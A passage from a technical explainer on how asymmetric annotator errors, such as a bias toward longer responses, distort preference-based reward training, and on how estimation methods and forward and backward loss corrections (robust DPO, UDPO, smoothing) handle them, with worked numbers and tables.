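| Correct, but only 73% of error-free annotators would agree | 22.5% | 47.5% | 25 points |
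| From an expert with the same flip rates and independent mistakes | 20.6% | 34.3% | 13.7 points |

The measured gap between the two error rates is unaffected by random mistakes and close pairs, but it shrinks by nearly half if the expert shares the annotator's preference for longer responses. If the expert and the annotator made mistakes on exactly the same pairs, the annotator would appear to make none.

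Close pairs also increase the number of labels that experts must check. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. An expert's verdict does little to reveal guessing on a pair that divides people 60 to 40, because two careful judges would agree on it only 52% of the time, compared with 50% if one of them guessed. The study estimates that, even under optimistic assumptions, detecting careless work reliably takes 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator on three of four preference datasets. The fourth, whose pairs mostly have a clear winner, requires far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a few hundred checks is so many that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling, and it would then need a way to assess them.

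Four of the same researchers propose choosing the test pairs more carefully in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). They argue that these "gold" pairs should have answers that are certain and should look like ordinary pairs. They rank pairs by how confident a reward model is about the winner and take the top of the list, which human experts can then filter. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label for over 90% of the pairs in the top tenth.

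They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators. Some of the test questions were real gold pairs, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed the test did better on the remaining questions than those who failed, and the difference was larger when the test used gold pairs. An obvious test mainly shows whether annotators notice it. The proposed test of a few tens to a hundred questions is large enough to spot careless work but small for estimating two error rates. With 50 pairs in each direction, the standard errors for the long-answer annotator would be 3.1 and 6.5 percentage points.

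Choosing the most certain pairs makes the test easier than the real work, which can distort the estimates if flip rates vary between pairs. A constant bias towards longer responses has little effect on clear pairs, so an annotator with this bias could look almost unbiased on an easy test. A reward model with a length bias can also skew the selection, since it will assign the highest confidence to pairs in which the longer response wins. Choosing gold pairs separately for each direction, and at several levels of difficulty, would reduce both problems, though the harder pairs need more careful checking.

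### Judging each pair in both orders

For slot, judging every pair in both orders reveals the gap between the flip rates without any gold pairs, as noted earlier. The better response comes first in half the judgments, where it wins with probability 1 − ε₊. In the other half the worse response comes first and wins with probability ε₋. The first slot's share of all choices is therefore

$$f = \tfrac12(1-\varepsilon_+) + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon_- = \tfrac12 + \frac{\varepsilon_- - \varepsilon_+}{2}.$$

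If an annotator sees each pair in both orders and chooses the first response 60% of the time, the two error rates differ by 0.20. This holds even if people disagree about which response is better, because each response appears once in each position, so any true preference for it cancels out.

The level of the flip rates also cancels out, leaving only the gap between them. A first-choice rate of 60% fits flip rates of 0% and 20%, which would make the annotator right 90% of the time on pairs with a certain winner, but it fits rates of 35% and 55% equally well, which would lower that figure to 55%. But a developer who needs only the gap can estimate it without gold pairs. With flip rates of 5% and 30%, judging 200 pairs in both orders estimates the gap with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, the same as judging 200 gold pairs in each direction.

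Comparing the two verdicts on each pair can reveal more, but only under strong assumptions. If every pair has a certain winner and mistakes in the two orders are independent, the annotator picks the first slot both times with probability ε₋(1 − ε₊) and the second slot both times with probability ε₊(1 − ε₋). Shares of 28.5% and 3.5% then imply that ε₊ is 5% and ε₋ is 30%, assuming the two rates sum to less than 1. Real annotators may break both assumptions. Repeating a mistake in both orders makes the estimated rates too low, while genuine disagreement about close pairs makes them too high.

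None of this works for length, which stays the same in either slot.

### Several labels for the same pair

Repeated labels are another way to manage without gold pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests having annotators label some pairs twice without telling them, and checking whether the two labels agree. This detects guessing well, since a guesser agrees with themselves only half the time, but it doesn't detect one-sided error. If mistakes were independent, the long-answer annotator would agree with themselves on 74% of pairs whose winner is certain, compared with 71% for an annotator with flip rates of 17.5% in both directions. An annotator who always picked the longer response would agree with themselves every time.

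Two labels per pair are not enough to determine both rates, even if they come from different people. The table compares two explanations of the same data, on the assumption that all annotators have the same flip rates and make mistakes independently.

| Labels on a pair | Rates of 5% and 30%, A better in 50% of pairs | Rates of 15.2% both ways, A better in 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, both A | 49.6% | 49.6% |
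| Two labels, one of each | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Two labels, both B | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Three labels, all A | 44.2% | 41.6% |
| Three labels, all B | 17.2% | 19.8% |

With two labels per example, a strong length bias looks exactly like symmetric noise in a dataset where longer responses are often better, but a third label separates them. *InstanT* (2023), a study of training with partly labelled data, states more generally that three informative labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates. A label is informative if its two flip rates don't add up to exactly 1.

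In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published what is now the standard method for estimating the rates from such data. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often they record each label for each true preference. For two responses, this is the table that defined the flip rates at the start. Nobody knows the true preferences, so the method alternates between estimating them and estimating the matrices, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM).

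1. Start with a guess for each pair, such as the share of annotators who recorded A.
2. Treat the guess as a weight. A pair with a weight of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a pair in which A is better and 0.3 of one in which B is. Use these weighted counts to estimate each annotator's two flip rates, and π, the share of pairs in which A is better. (This is the maximization step.)
3. Use those estimates to recalculate, for each pair, the probability γ that A is truly better. (This is the expectation step.)
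4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If annotator j recorded the label ℓⱼ,

$$\gamma = \frac{\pi\prod_j P_j(\ell_j\mid A)}{\pi\prod_j P_j(\ell_j\mid A) + (1-\pi)\prod_j P_j(\ell_j\mid B)}.$$

Suppose three annotators each have an estimated 5% chance of choosing B when A is better and a 30% chance of choosing A when B is better. π is 0.5, and they record A, A and B for a pair. The numerator of γ is 0.5 × 0.95² × 0.05 and the other term in the denominator is 0.5 × 0.30² × 0.70, so γ is 0.42. B is the more likely winner although it lost the vote, because these annotators choose A by mistake much more often than B. In the next round of step 2, the pair adds 0.58 to the count of wrong choices in favour of A for each annotator who chose A.

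Each round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Another solution fits equally well but reverses every true preference and implies that the annotators are mostly wrong. A starting guess based on the votes usually avoids this reversed solution.

### Matrices reduced to a single score

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They allow ties, so each annotator has a three-by-three matrix, which can also describe someone who often declares a tie to avoid choosing. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, 12% of pairs were ties under simple voting and 29% were ties under the EM estimates. Huang and colleagues drop tied pairs before training.

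They use the full matrix to infer which response is better. They then average its diagonal, the annotator's accuracy for each true preference, into one reliability score that helps set each pair's weight in training. Averaging discards the direction of the errors. Ignoring ties, the long-answer annotator scores (0.95 + 0.70)/2 = 0.825, the same as an annotator with a flip rate of 17.5% in both directions. If the three annotators in the example had that symmetric rate, their votes of A, A and B would give A a probability of 0.825 instead of 0.42.

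The matrix shows a length bias only if A is always the longer response. If the labels A and B are arbitrary, the matrix doesn't distinguish errors that favor the longer response from errors that favor the shorter one, so averaging the two error rates loses no information.

Estimates for individual annotators also need plenty of labels. On MultiPref the scores averaged 0.646, and a long tail fell below 0.4. Huang and colleagues attribute the tail mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. Estimating a separate rate for each direction is harder still, because each rate uses only part of an annotator's labels. If someone labelled ten pairs in which B was better and got three wrong, the estimate of ε₋ would be 30% with a standard error of about 14 points, even if the true preferences were known. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so the study used each label's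 place in the list to stand in for the annotator. A matrix estimated this way may describe a mixture of people. Huang and colleagues tested their estimates by training models with them, but the models could improve even if the estimated error rates were wrong.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, assign each worker a single number from the start. Worker s prefers response X to response Y with probability

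$$\sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r(X)-r(Y))\big),$$

where β_s is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who reverses every preference. An EM algorithm estimates these numbers and the reward scores together, without gold pairs. The model handles careless and hostile workers but has no place for a preference between equally good responses. Whatever β_s is, the worker picks each of them half the time, whereas the long-answer annotator picks the longer one 62.5% of the time.

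Shejole and colleagues say they leave out influences such as screen position, and they describe other models that include them. The mixture model FactorBT estimates how often each worker attends to quality and how irrelevant features affect the other choices. If length is one of those features, its parameters give both flip rates. BARP, a 2024 model by Ferrara and colleagues, gives each evaluator a constant bias towards items from a particular group. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model by Chen and colleagues, has only one flip rate per worker and needs gold pairs to start.

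### Mistakes that annotators share

All these methods estimate errors from disagreement, so they can miss a bias that affects everyone. Suppose length misleads every annotator on the same pairs, so that in the count of 1,000 comparisons they all wrongly choose the longer response in 150 pairs and the shorter in 25. They would agree on every pair, and Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that every annotator's error rates were zero and that the longer response was better in 62.5% of the pairs.

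The three-label example recovered a bias that all the annotators had, so equal flip rates across annotators are not the problem. It worked because their mistakes were independent once the true preference was fixed. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits a recorded label into the item's true value, an error that the item causes in everyone, an annotator's stable tendency, and momentary noise. Comparing annotators can reveal their individual tendencies, and repeated labels can reveal the noise. But the true value and the shared error both depend only on the item, so more annotators cannot separate them.

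The model that Shejole and colleagues use can miss a shared bias even when the workers' mistakes are independent. If every worker favours length to the same degree, the model fits most of the labels by assigning higher rewards to long responses, and it still rates the workers as competent. If only a few workers favour length, the model rates them as less reliable than the others, but their scores don't show the direction of their bias.

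Shared mistakes are common among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority of 100 human labels served as the truth for each of 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as

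$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx 2.2$$

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Many of these mistakes went the same way. Wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of them, although it was the correct answer to only 16.5% of the items.

Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual majority vote reached 72.0%, and Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse, at 70.7%. Even when Kohli gave the aggregation methods access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. Accurate error rates for each judge are therefore not enough when the judges fail on the same items. Most of the tasks were classification, but a test with pairwise preferences also gave about two effective votes.

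A likely cause, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), is that AI judges share training data, model families and later training. *CARE* (2026) tries to directly model the hidden influences, such as verbosity or formality, that sway all the judges at once. Kohli cites a reduction in aggregation error of up to 25% for this method. The method still has to distinguish these influences from quality, which is difficult if every judge rewards both. A small set of gold pairs provides an independent check, as long as the people who labeled them don't share the judges' bias.

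### One label per pair

Many preference datasets have neither gold pairs nor repeated labels. The only remaining evidence about the error rates is the range of the observed preference probability q, which runs from ε₋ when B is certain to be better to 1 − ε₊ when A is. Someone who could observe both ends of this range could calculate both rates. For the long-answer annotator, the ends are 0.30 and 0.95, so ε₋ is 0.30 and ε₊ is 0.05.

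This works only if some pairs are certain in each direction. If η runs from 0.05 to 0.80 in the dataset, q runs from about 0.33 to 0.82, and the flip rates estimated from those endpoints are 33% and 18%. The estimated gap between the rates is 15 points instead of 25, because the dataset has clearer wins for short responses than for long ones.

Without pairs whose true preference is certain, many explanations fit the same labels, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains. A range from 0.30 to 0.95 could come from the long-answer annotator, or from an annotator who never makes a mistake in a dataset where the true preference probabilities run from 0.30 to 0.95. The observed range sets upper limits, since ε₋ cannot exceed the lowest q and ε₊ cannot exceed 1 minus the highest q. Assuming that certain pairs exist sets both flip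 rates to these limits.

Pairs with a certain winner are called anchor points. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, describe the usual way to use them. For preference labels, it would work as follows:

1. Sort every pair so that A is the longer response, and train a model to predict the recorded label.
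2. Find the pair with the highest predicted chance of an A label, and take 1 minus that prediction as ε₊.
3. Find the pair with the lowest predicted chance of an A label, and take that prediction as ε₋.

Each rate then depends on the prediction for a single pair, and picking the most extreme prediction tends to select a pair on which the model is wrong. Suppose 100 pairs all have a true q of 0.30, and their predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest prediction will be about 0.175 on average, which puts ε₋ at 17.5% instead of 30%. More data reduces the error slowly. In the worst case that de Juan and colleagues cite, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where d is the number of input features and α measures how smoothly the probability varies. With α = 1 and only ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

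Their alternative averages over a group of pairs. They train a classifier on half of the data, use it to select the pairs in the other half that it assigns to each label most confidently, and count the recorded labels in each group. With 500 selected pairs in which B is certain to be better, the standard error for an ε₋ of 30% is 2 points. But if A is truly better in 10% of the selected pairs, the estimate rises to 36.5%. Selecting fewer pairs makes the group purer but the estimate noisier. If the dataset has no nearly certain pairs, some bias remains no matter how much data there is.

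The guarantee that de Juan and colleagues prove also weakens as the labels get worse, because it multiplies the effect of impure selection by 2/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋). This factor is about 3 for the long-answer annotator and about 9 for flip rates of 72% and 6%, like those of Llama 3.1 70B on summaries.

Instead of searching for anchor points, one can assume a particular curve for true preferences. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits rewards to one part of its comparisons, freezes them, and then estimates a flip rate and the scale of the rewards on the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, error-free choices become nearly unanimous at large margins, so if agreement in the recorded choices levels off below that, it suggests that some were flipped. The estimate needs new comparisons because a reward model that had memorised wrong labels would make them look correct.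 The study estimates a single symmetric rate, which is identifiable only below one half. Fitting a separate limit at each end of the curve would give two rates, but if the frozen rewards had learned a preference for length, choices caused by that preference would no longer look like errors.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that estimates of this kind are brittle in reward modelling. Errors in preference data, they say, typically depend on the content, with complex or ambiguous prompts causing more disagreement, so one pair of rates describes them badly. In their survey of datasets, Cleanlab, a tool that detects suspicious labels, flagged 3.6% of the samples in HelpSteer and 39% in Anthropic HH. These figures are not flip rates, because they don't separate the two directions of error and a suspicious label may only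 reflect an unusual opinion.

If flip rates vary from pair to pair, one label per pair cannot determine them without further assumptions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Qu et al., 2025) allows this variation and assumes that the flip probability follows a logistic regression on features such as the difference in length and the reward margin. The method alternates between updating this regression and training the language model. The regression can represent errors that become more common as the length difference grows. But the reward margin comes from the language model being trained, so if that model has already learned to prefer long responses, the method may mistake correct labels favoring short ones for flips.

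## Correcting the training loss when the two rates are known

A developer who knows both flip rates can use them to correct the training loss in two ways. Forward correction applies the flip rates to the model's prediction before comparing it with the recorded label. Backward correction changes the loss for each label so that the effect of the flips cancels out on average. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues named both methods in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016).

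Both methods require knowing whether each record is an "A" or a "B" label. When the labels are defined by length, a record in the "chosen, rejected" format is an "A" label if the chosen response is longer and a "B" label otherwise.

### Forward correction

An ordinary reward model treats σ(u) as the chance that the annotator records A. But σ(u) should estimate the true preference probability η, and the annotator records A with a different probability:

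$$p = (1-\varepsilon_+)\,\sigma(u) + \varepsilon_-\,\sigma(-u).$$

Forward correction therefore uses a loss of −log p for an "A" label and −log(1 − p) for a "B" label, which equals −log[ε₊σ(u) + (1 − ε₋)σ(−u)]. For the long-answer annotator, the two losses are −log[0.30 + 0.65σ(u)] and −log[0.70 − 0.65σ(u)].

If a share q of many labels for a pair favours A, the average cost is lowest where p = q, which means

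$$\sigma(u) = \frac{q-\varepsilon_-}{1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-}.$$

This correction reverses the distortion exactly. For two equally good responses, q = 0.625, so the model learns σ(u) = 0.5 and a margin of 0 instead of 0.51. At η = 0.4, it learns the correct margin of −0.41 instead of +0.24. Patrini and colleagues prove more generally that, with a flexible enough model and unlimited data, the corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean labels.

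The same idea works for other models of the annotator. If the annotator has a constant bias b towards A, the loss for an "A" label becomes −log σ(u + b). After training, the developer discards the noise model and keeps the reward scores.

### Backward correction

Backward correction looks for two costs, L_A for an "A" label and L_B for a "B" label, whose average over the flips equals the clean loss. Let ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) be the ordinary cost of an "A" label, so that ℓ(−u) is the ordinary cost of a "B" label. The two requirements, one for each direction, are

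$$(1-\varepsilon_+)L_A + \varepsilon_+L_B = \ell(u), \qquad \varepsilon_-L_A + (1-\varepsilon_-)L_B = \ell(-u).$$

Natarajan and colleagues solved these equations in 2013:

$$L_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon_-)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon_+\,\ell(-u)}{1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-}, \qquad L_B = \frac{(1-\varepsilon_+)\,\ell(-u) - \varepsilon_-\,\ell(u)}{1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-}.$$

We can check the solution for the case where A is truly better by substituting both corrected losses into the first equation. In the numerator, the coefficients of ℓ(−u) are −(1 − ε₊)ε₊ and ε₊(1 − ε₊), which cancel. The coefficient of ℓ(u) is (1 − ε₊)(1 − ε₋) − ε₊ε₋, which equals 1 − ε₊ − ε₋ and cancels the denominator. That leaves ℓ(u), the clean loss. The same steps with the signs swapped give ℓ(−u) when B is better.

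For the long-answer annotator, the corrected loss is 1.08ℓ(u) − 0.08ℓ(−u) for an "A" label and 1.46ℓ(−u) − 0.46ℓ(u) for a "B" label. The "B" labels get more weight to compensate for the 30% of the shorter response's wins that the annotator wrongly gave to the longer one.

With the logistic loss, ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, so the corrected loss is ℓ(u) − 0.08u for an "A" label and ℓ(−u) + 0.46u for a "B" label. Backward correction therefore adds a constant to the slope of each label's loss, however confident the model already is. Forward correction changes the slopes quite differently. A slope of 0.5 means that a label moves the margin half as strongly as the maximum under the ordinary loss.

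| Label and current margin | Uncorrected | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" at a margin of 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| "B" at a margin of 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| "A" at a margin of −5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| "B" at a margin of +5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.45 |

At a margin of 0, both methods give a "B" label 1.67 times the gradient of an "A" label, which offsets the annotator's 62.5 to 37.5 split on equal pairs. The methods differ when a label contradicts a confident model. Forward correction treats the label as a probable flip and gives it almost no gradient, whereas backward correction gives it a larger gradient than usual and relies on other labels to cancel the error if the label is wrong. Forward correction can therefore leave a model stuck if it becomes confident of the wrong answer early in training. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the backward logistic loss is convex in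 the margin, so it doesn't have this problem.

Patrini and colleagues compared the methods on a task with noise much like the long-answer annotator's. They trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after flipping 5% of the labels in one direction and 40% in the other. These are the average accuracies on clean test labels:

| Training | Word-embedding network | Network with an LSTM layer |
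|---|---|---|
| No added flips, no correction | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Flips, no correction | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Flips, backward, true rates | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Flips, forward, true rates | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Flips, backward, estimated rates | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Flips, forward, estimated rates | 73.0% | 84.2% |

Both corrections recover most of the lost accuracy when the error rates are right. Forward correction did better overall on the image tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. With 100 classes and 60% of each class's labels moved to another class, it reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for backward correction. Patrini and colleagues suspect that numerical problems or difficult optimisation caused the gap, since both methods are correct in theory. The film reviews are the closer comparison for preference labels, which also have only two values.

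### The same losses with one rate

When the two rates are equal, these corrections reduce to existing methods for preference labels. Below, m is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one, and ε is the shared flip rate.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the backward form:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

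They also wrote down the forward loss, but set it aside because its average differs from the clean loss. This difference doesn't rule out the forward loss, because its minimum is still in the right place.

Wang and colleagues arrived at the forward form in 2026 by working out how noise distorts the learned margin and then inverting the distortion. Their loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

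It differs from the forward loss only by a constant, which does not affect training. They call it URM (unbiased reward model) when m comes from a reward model and UDPO (unbiased direct preference optimization) when m comes from the policy.

Their noise model has a single rate, but adapting the loss to two rates would be easy. The developer would set *a* to ε₋/(1 − ε₊) when the chosen response is the longer one and to ε₊/(1 − ε₋) when it is the shorter one. For the long-answer annotator, the two values of *a* are 0.32 and 0.07.

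Label smoothing is an older approach, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). Its loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m), which adds a fraction of the opposite label's loss where robust DPO subtracts it. At ε = 0.175, the weights on ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) are 0.825 and 0.175 for smoothing, and 1.27 and −0.27 for robust DPO. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) makes the same connection for classification, where loss correction amounts to label smoothing at a negative rate, with a separate term for unequal flip rates.

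Label smoothing shrinks margins that flipped labels have already shrunk, so it doesn't undo the noise. The smoothed loss is lowest when σ(u) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q, the share that would result from randomly flipping the recorded labels again at rate ε. Smoothing does make the model more cautious, which can help a network that would otherwise memorise wrong labels.

### Experiments with single-rate corrections

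Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed clearly, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 when trained on the clean labels and 0.88 when trained on the noisy ones. On the noisy labels, robust DPO reached 0.99, while cDPO, which uses label smoothing, reached 0.83. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model first and then optimised the policy against it. The reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the backward form.

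Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Anthropic HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-5 judged each response against one from the model before preference training. To test a reward model, they used the response it scored highest out of 20. The table gives win rates averaged over both datasets and all three flip rates.

| Correction | DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B | Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B |
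|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 65.9% | 75.5% | 63.9% |
| Smoothing | 70.7% | 63.6% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Backward (robust DPO and its reward-model version) | 84.7% | 74.5% | 75.7% | 65.9% |
| Forward (UDPO and URM) | 85.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 70.1% |

The forward form has the highest average in every column, though its lead over robust DPO on Llama is small. On TL;DR with 40% flips, however, the Llama model reached 77.2% with UDPO and 82.9% with Dr.DPO, another robust variant. UDPO also beat ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback with larger models, raising the win rate of Qwen-3-14B from 65.7% to 73.0%. In a small check with three human annotators and 100 prompts, UDPO won 67.6% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.6%.

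These results show that the forward loss trains well, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by correcting the noise. Even on TL;DR's original labels, with no added flips, UDPO raised the Llama model's win rate from 72.2% to 86.3%. Those labels contain some errors, so noise correction could explain part of the gain, but the loss also changes which pairs influence training most, and that could explain it too. Wang and colleagues tried only three values of a (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), which correspond to flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, so they never tested a low assumed rate on the original labels.

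In a further test on HH with Qwen-3-1.7B, Wang and colleagues flipped labels more often when a reward model had given the two responses similar scores. With 20% of the labels flipped on average, UDPO had a win rate of 77.9% and DPO had 68.7%. But neither study was designed to make errors more common in one direction, such as towards longer responses, so their results don't show how a single-rate correction performs when the two rates differ, though this can be worked out from the formulas.

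### What a single rate does to two-rate noise

Suppose that a developer checks the long-answer annotator's labels on a balanced set of pairs, finds that 17.5% are wrong, and corrects for that rate in both directions. Robust DPO and UDPO then have the same best fit, (q − 0.175)/0.65. Substituting q = 0.30 + 0.65η gives

$$\sigma(u) = \eta + \frac{\varepsilon_--\varepsilon_+}{2\,(1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-)} = \eta + 0.19.$$

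The correction restores the scale of the preferences but leaves each one 19 points too favourable to the longer response. For two equally good responses, it turns an observed share of 0.625 into 0.69, so the false margin grows from 0.51 to 0.81. This happens because the flips had shrunk the length bias along with everything else, and the correction reverses that.

| η | True margin | No correction | Smoothing at 17.5% | Single-rate correction at 17.5% |
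|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.70 | −0.44 | −1.14 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.44 |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | +0.24 | +0.16 | +0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.51 | +0.33 | +0.81 |
| 0.80 | +1.39 | +1.52 | +0.89 | +4.86 |
| 0.95 | +2.94 | +2.41 | +1.22 | no limit |

The single-rate correction helps in the top two rows, where the shorter response is clearly better. In every other row except the last, it moves the margin further from its true value. In the last row it overshoots without limit, because once η exceeds 0.81 the corrected probability would have to be above 1, so training keeps raising the margin in favor of the longer response. The shorter response can never lead by more than 1.43, even when every error-free annotator would choose it.

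Neither smoothing nor the single-rate correction changes which response comes out ahead, so the turning point stays at η = 0.31. But the single-rate correction can make the policy much worse. At β = 0.1, the uncorrected margin multiplies the odds of the longer of two equal responses by about 165, and the correction raises this factor to about 3,300.

The average of the two error rates is correct for slot errors under balanced presentation, but it is wrong for errors that depend on response length, even if the developer has measured it accurately.

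### A simpler fix that needs only the gap

Natarajan and colleagues propose a second method, which multiplies the ordinary loss by a fixed weight for each label. The weight is (1 + ε₊ − ε₋)/2 for "A" labels and (1 − ε₊ + ε₋)/2 for "B" labels, so it depends only on the difference between the two rates. For the long-answer annotator, the weights are 0.375 and 0.625, so the 62.5% of labels that favour the longer of two equal responses carry the same total weight as the other 37.5%.

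Weighting gives the right order for every pair but not the right margins. At η = 0.4, the learned margin is −0.27 instead of −0.41. At η = 0.95 and η = 0.05, the learned margins are 1.90 and −1.21 instead of 2.94 and −2.94. Weighting is still much better than the single-rate correction, and it can be easier to apply. When the error rates depend on slot, and the first response gets a share f of the choices with each pair shown in both orders, the weights are 1 − f for labels that favour the first slot and f for labels that favour the second.

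### High noise and negative losses

Backward correction divides by 1 − ε₊ − ε₋, so its weights grow rapidly as the sum of the rates approaches 1. For flip rates of 72% and 6%, like those of Llama 3.1 70B on summaries, the corrected loss for a vote for the first slot is 4.27ℓ(u) − 3.27ℓ(−u). The correction is still right on average, but individual labels have a very large effect.

The size of this effect follows from the difference between the two costs, L_B − L_A, which equals u/(1 − ε₊ − ε₋). When A is truly better, the standard deviation of the corrected cost is therefore

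$$\frac{|u|\sqrt{\varepsilon_+(1-\varepsilon_+)}}{1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-},$$

and the formula for B uses ε₋ in the square root. At a margin of 2, the long-answer annotator's labels have a standard deviation of 0.67 when the longer response is better and 1.41 when the shorter one is. With Llama's rates, the figure for a better first response is about 4.1.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division keeps the variance bounded without changing the best fit. But it also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the developer still needs more data. Forward correction has the same problem. Its loss values stay moderate, but as the sum of the rates approaches 1, its prediction p hardly depends on the margin, so the labels provide almost no information.

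A separate problem is that the backward loss can be negative. An ordinary loss cannot fall below 0, but the backward loss for a "B" label is about −4.6 at a margin of −10 and keeps falling as the margin does. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a large network can reduce its training loss indefinitely by memorising each label and pushing the margin further in that label's direction. The reduction from each further push shrinks towards zero under the ordinary loss but not under the backward loss. *SIGUA* (2018) uses a non-negative version of the backward loss because the true average loss can't be below 0.

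Patrini and colleagues suggest a gentler correction that mixes the table of error rates with one in which both rates are zero. An equal mix halves both rates, to 2.5% and 15% for the long-answer annotator. This makes the weights less extreme but leaves a false margin of 0.31 between equally good responses.

### When the rates are wrong

A correction with estimated rates gives σ(u) = (q − ε̂₋)/(1 − ε̂₊ − ε̂₋), where the hats mark the estimates. It puts the turning point in the right place as long as the gap between the estimates is correct, even if both are too high or too low. The table applies several wrong estimates to the long-answer annotator. Rows two to four use the rates that imperfect gold answers would produce, as calculated earlier.

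| Rates used (ε₊, ε₋) | Where they come from | Margin at η = 0.2 | Margin at η = 0.5 | Margin at η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30% | correct | −1.39 | 0 | +1.39 |
| 11.5%, 36.5% | 10% of gold answers wrong at random | −1.95 | 0 | +1.95 |
| 22.5%, 47.5% | gold pairs that are too close | no limit | 0 | no limit |
| 20.6%, 34.3% | an expert with the same length bias | −1.43 | +0.51 | no limit |
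| 0%, 25% | both rates 5 points too low | −1.15 | 0 | +1.15 |

If the error rates are estimated too high, the correction exaggerates preferences, and if they are estimated too low, it understates them. The expert's bias does more harm, because the correction then recovers what the expert would have recorded, including the false margin of 0.51.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the effect of misestimated error rates on six small classification datasets and found that accuracy usually changed little. However, the two true rates were equal in this test, and accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each example falls. A policy also depends on the size of the margin, so errors that leave accuracy unchanged can still make the policy worse.

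### Is it safe to overestimate the noise?

Wang and colleagues claim to prove that the forward loss still has the correct solution whenever the assumed flip rate is at least as high as the true one. They therefore advise that a = 0.8, which assumes 44% flips, is usually enough for a version of their loss that they rescale to keep training steps from becoming too small.

The proof assumes that every pair has one certain winner. The correct margin is then infinite, so overestimating the noise cannot make the learned margin too large. A synthetic test in the paper has the same limitation because it uses a single pair with a certain winner. The model correctly learns a preference close to 100% whether the assumed rate equals the true rate or exceeds it.

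The claim fails for margins when annotators can honestly disagree. Suppose that no labels are wrong and that 73% of annotators prefer one response, which is a margin of 1. Correcting for 20% flips raises the margin to 2.04, and assuming any rate above 27% makes it grow without limit. At a = 0.8, the margin is unbounded for every pair in which one response gets more than 56% of the labels. Another proof in the same paper, which shows that the loss still picks the right winner, also shows that the best margin is infinite when one response's share of the labels passes a threshold.

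With symmetric noise, overestimating the error rate exaggerates the strength of a preference but preserves the order of the two responses. Wang and colleagues' reward-model comparison would not have revealed this exaggeration, because choosing the best of 20 responses uses only the order of their scores.

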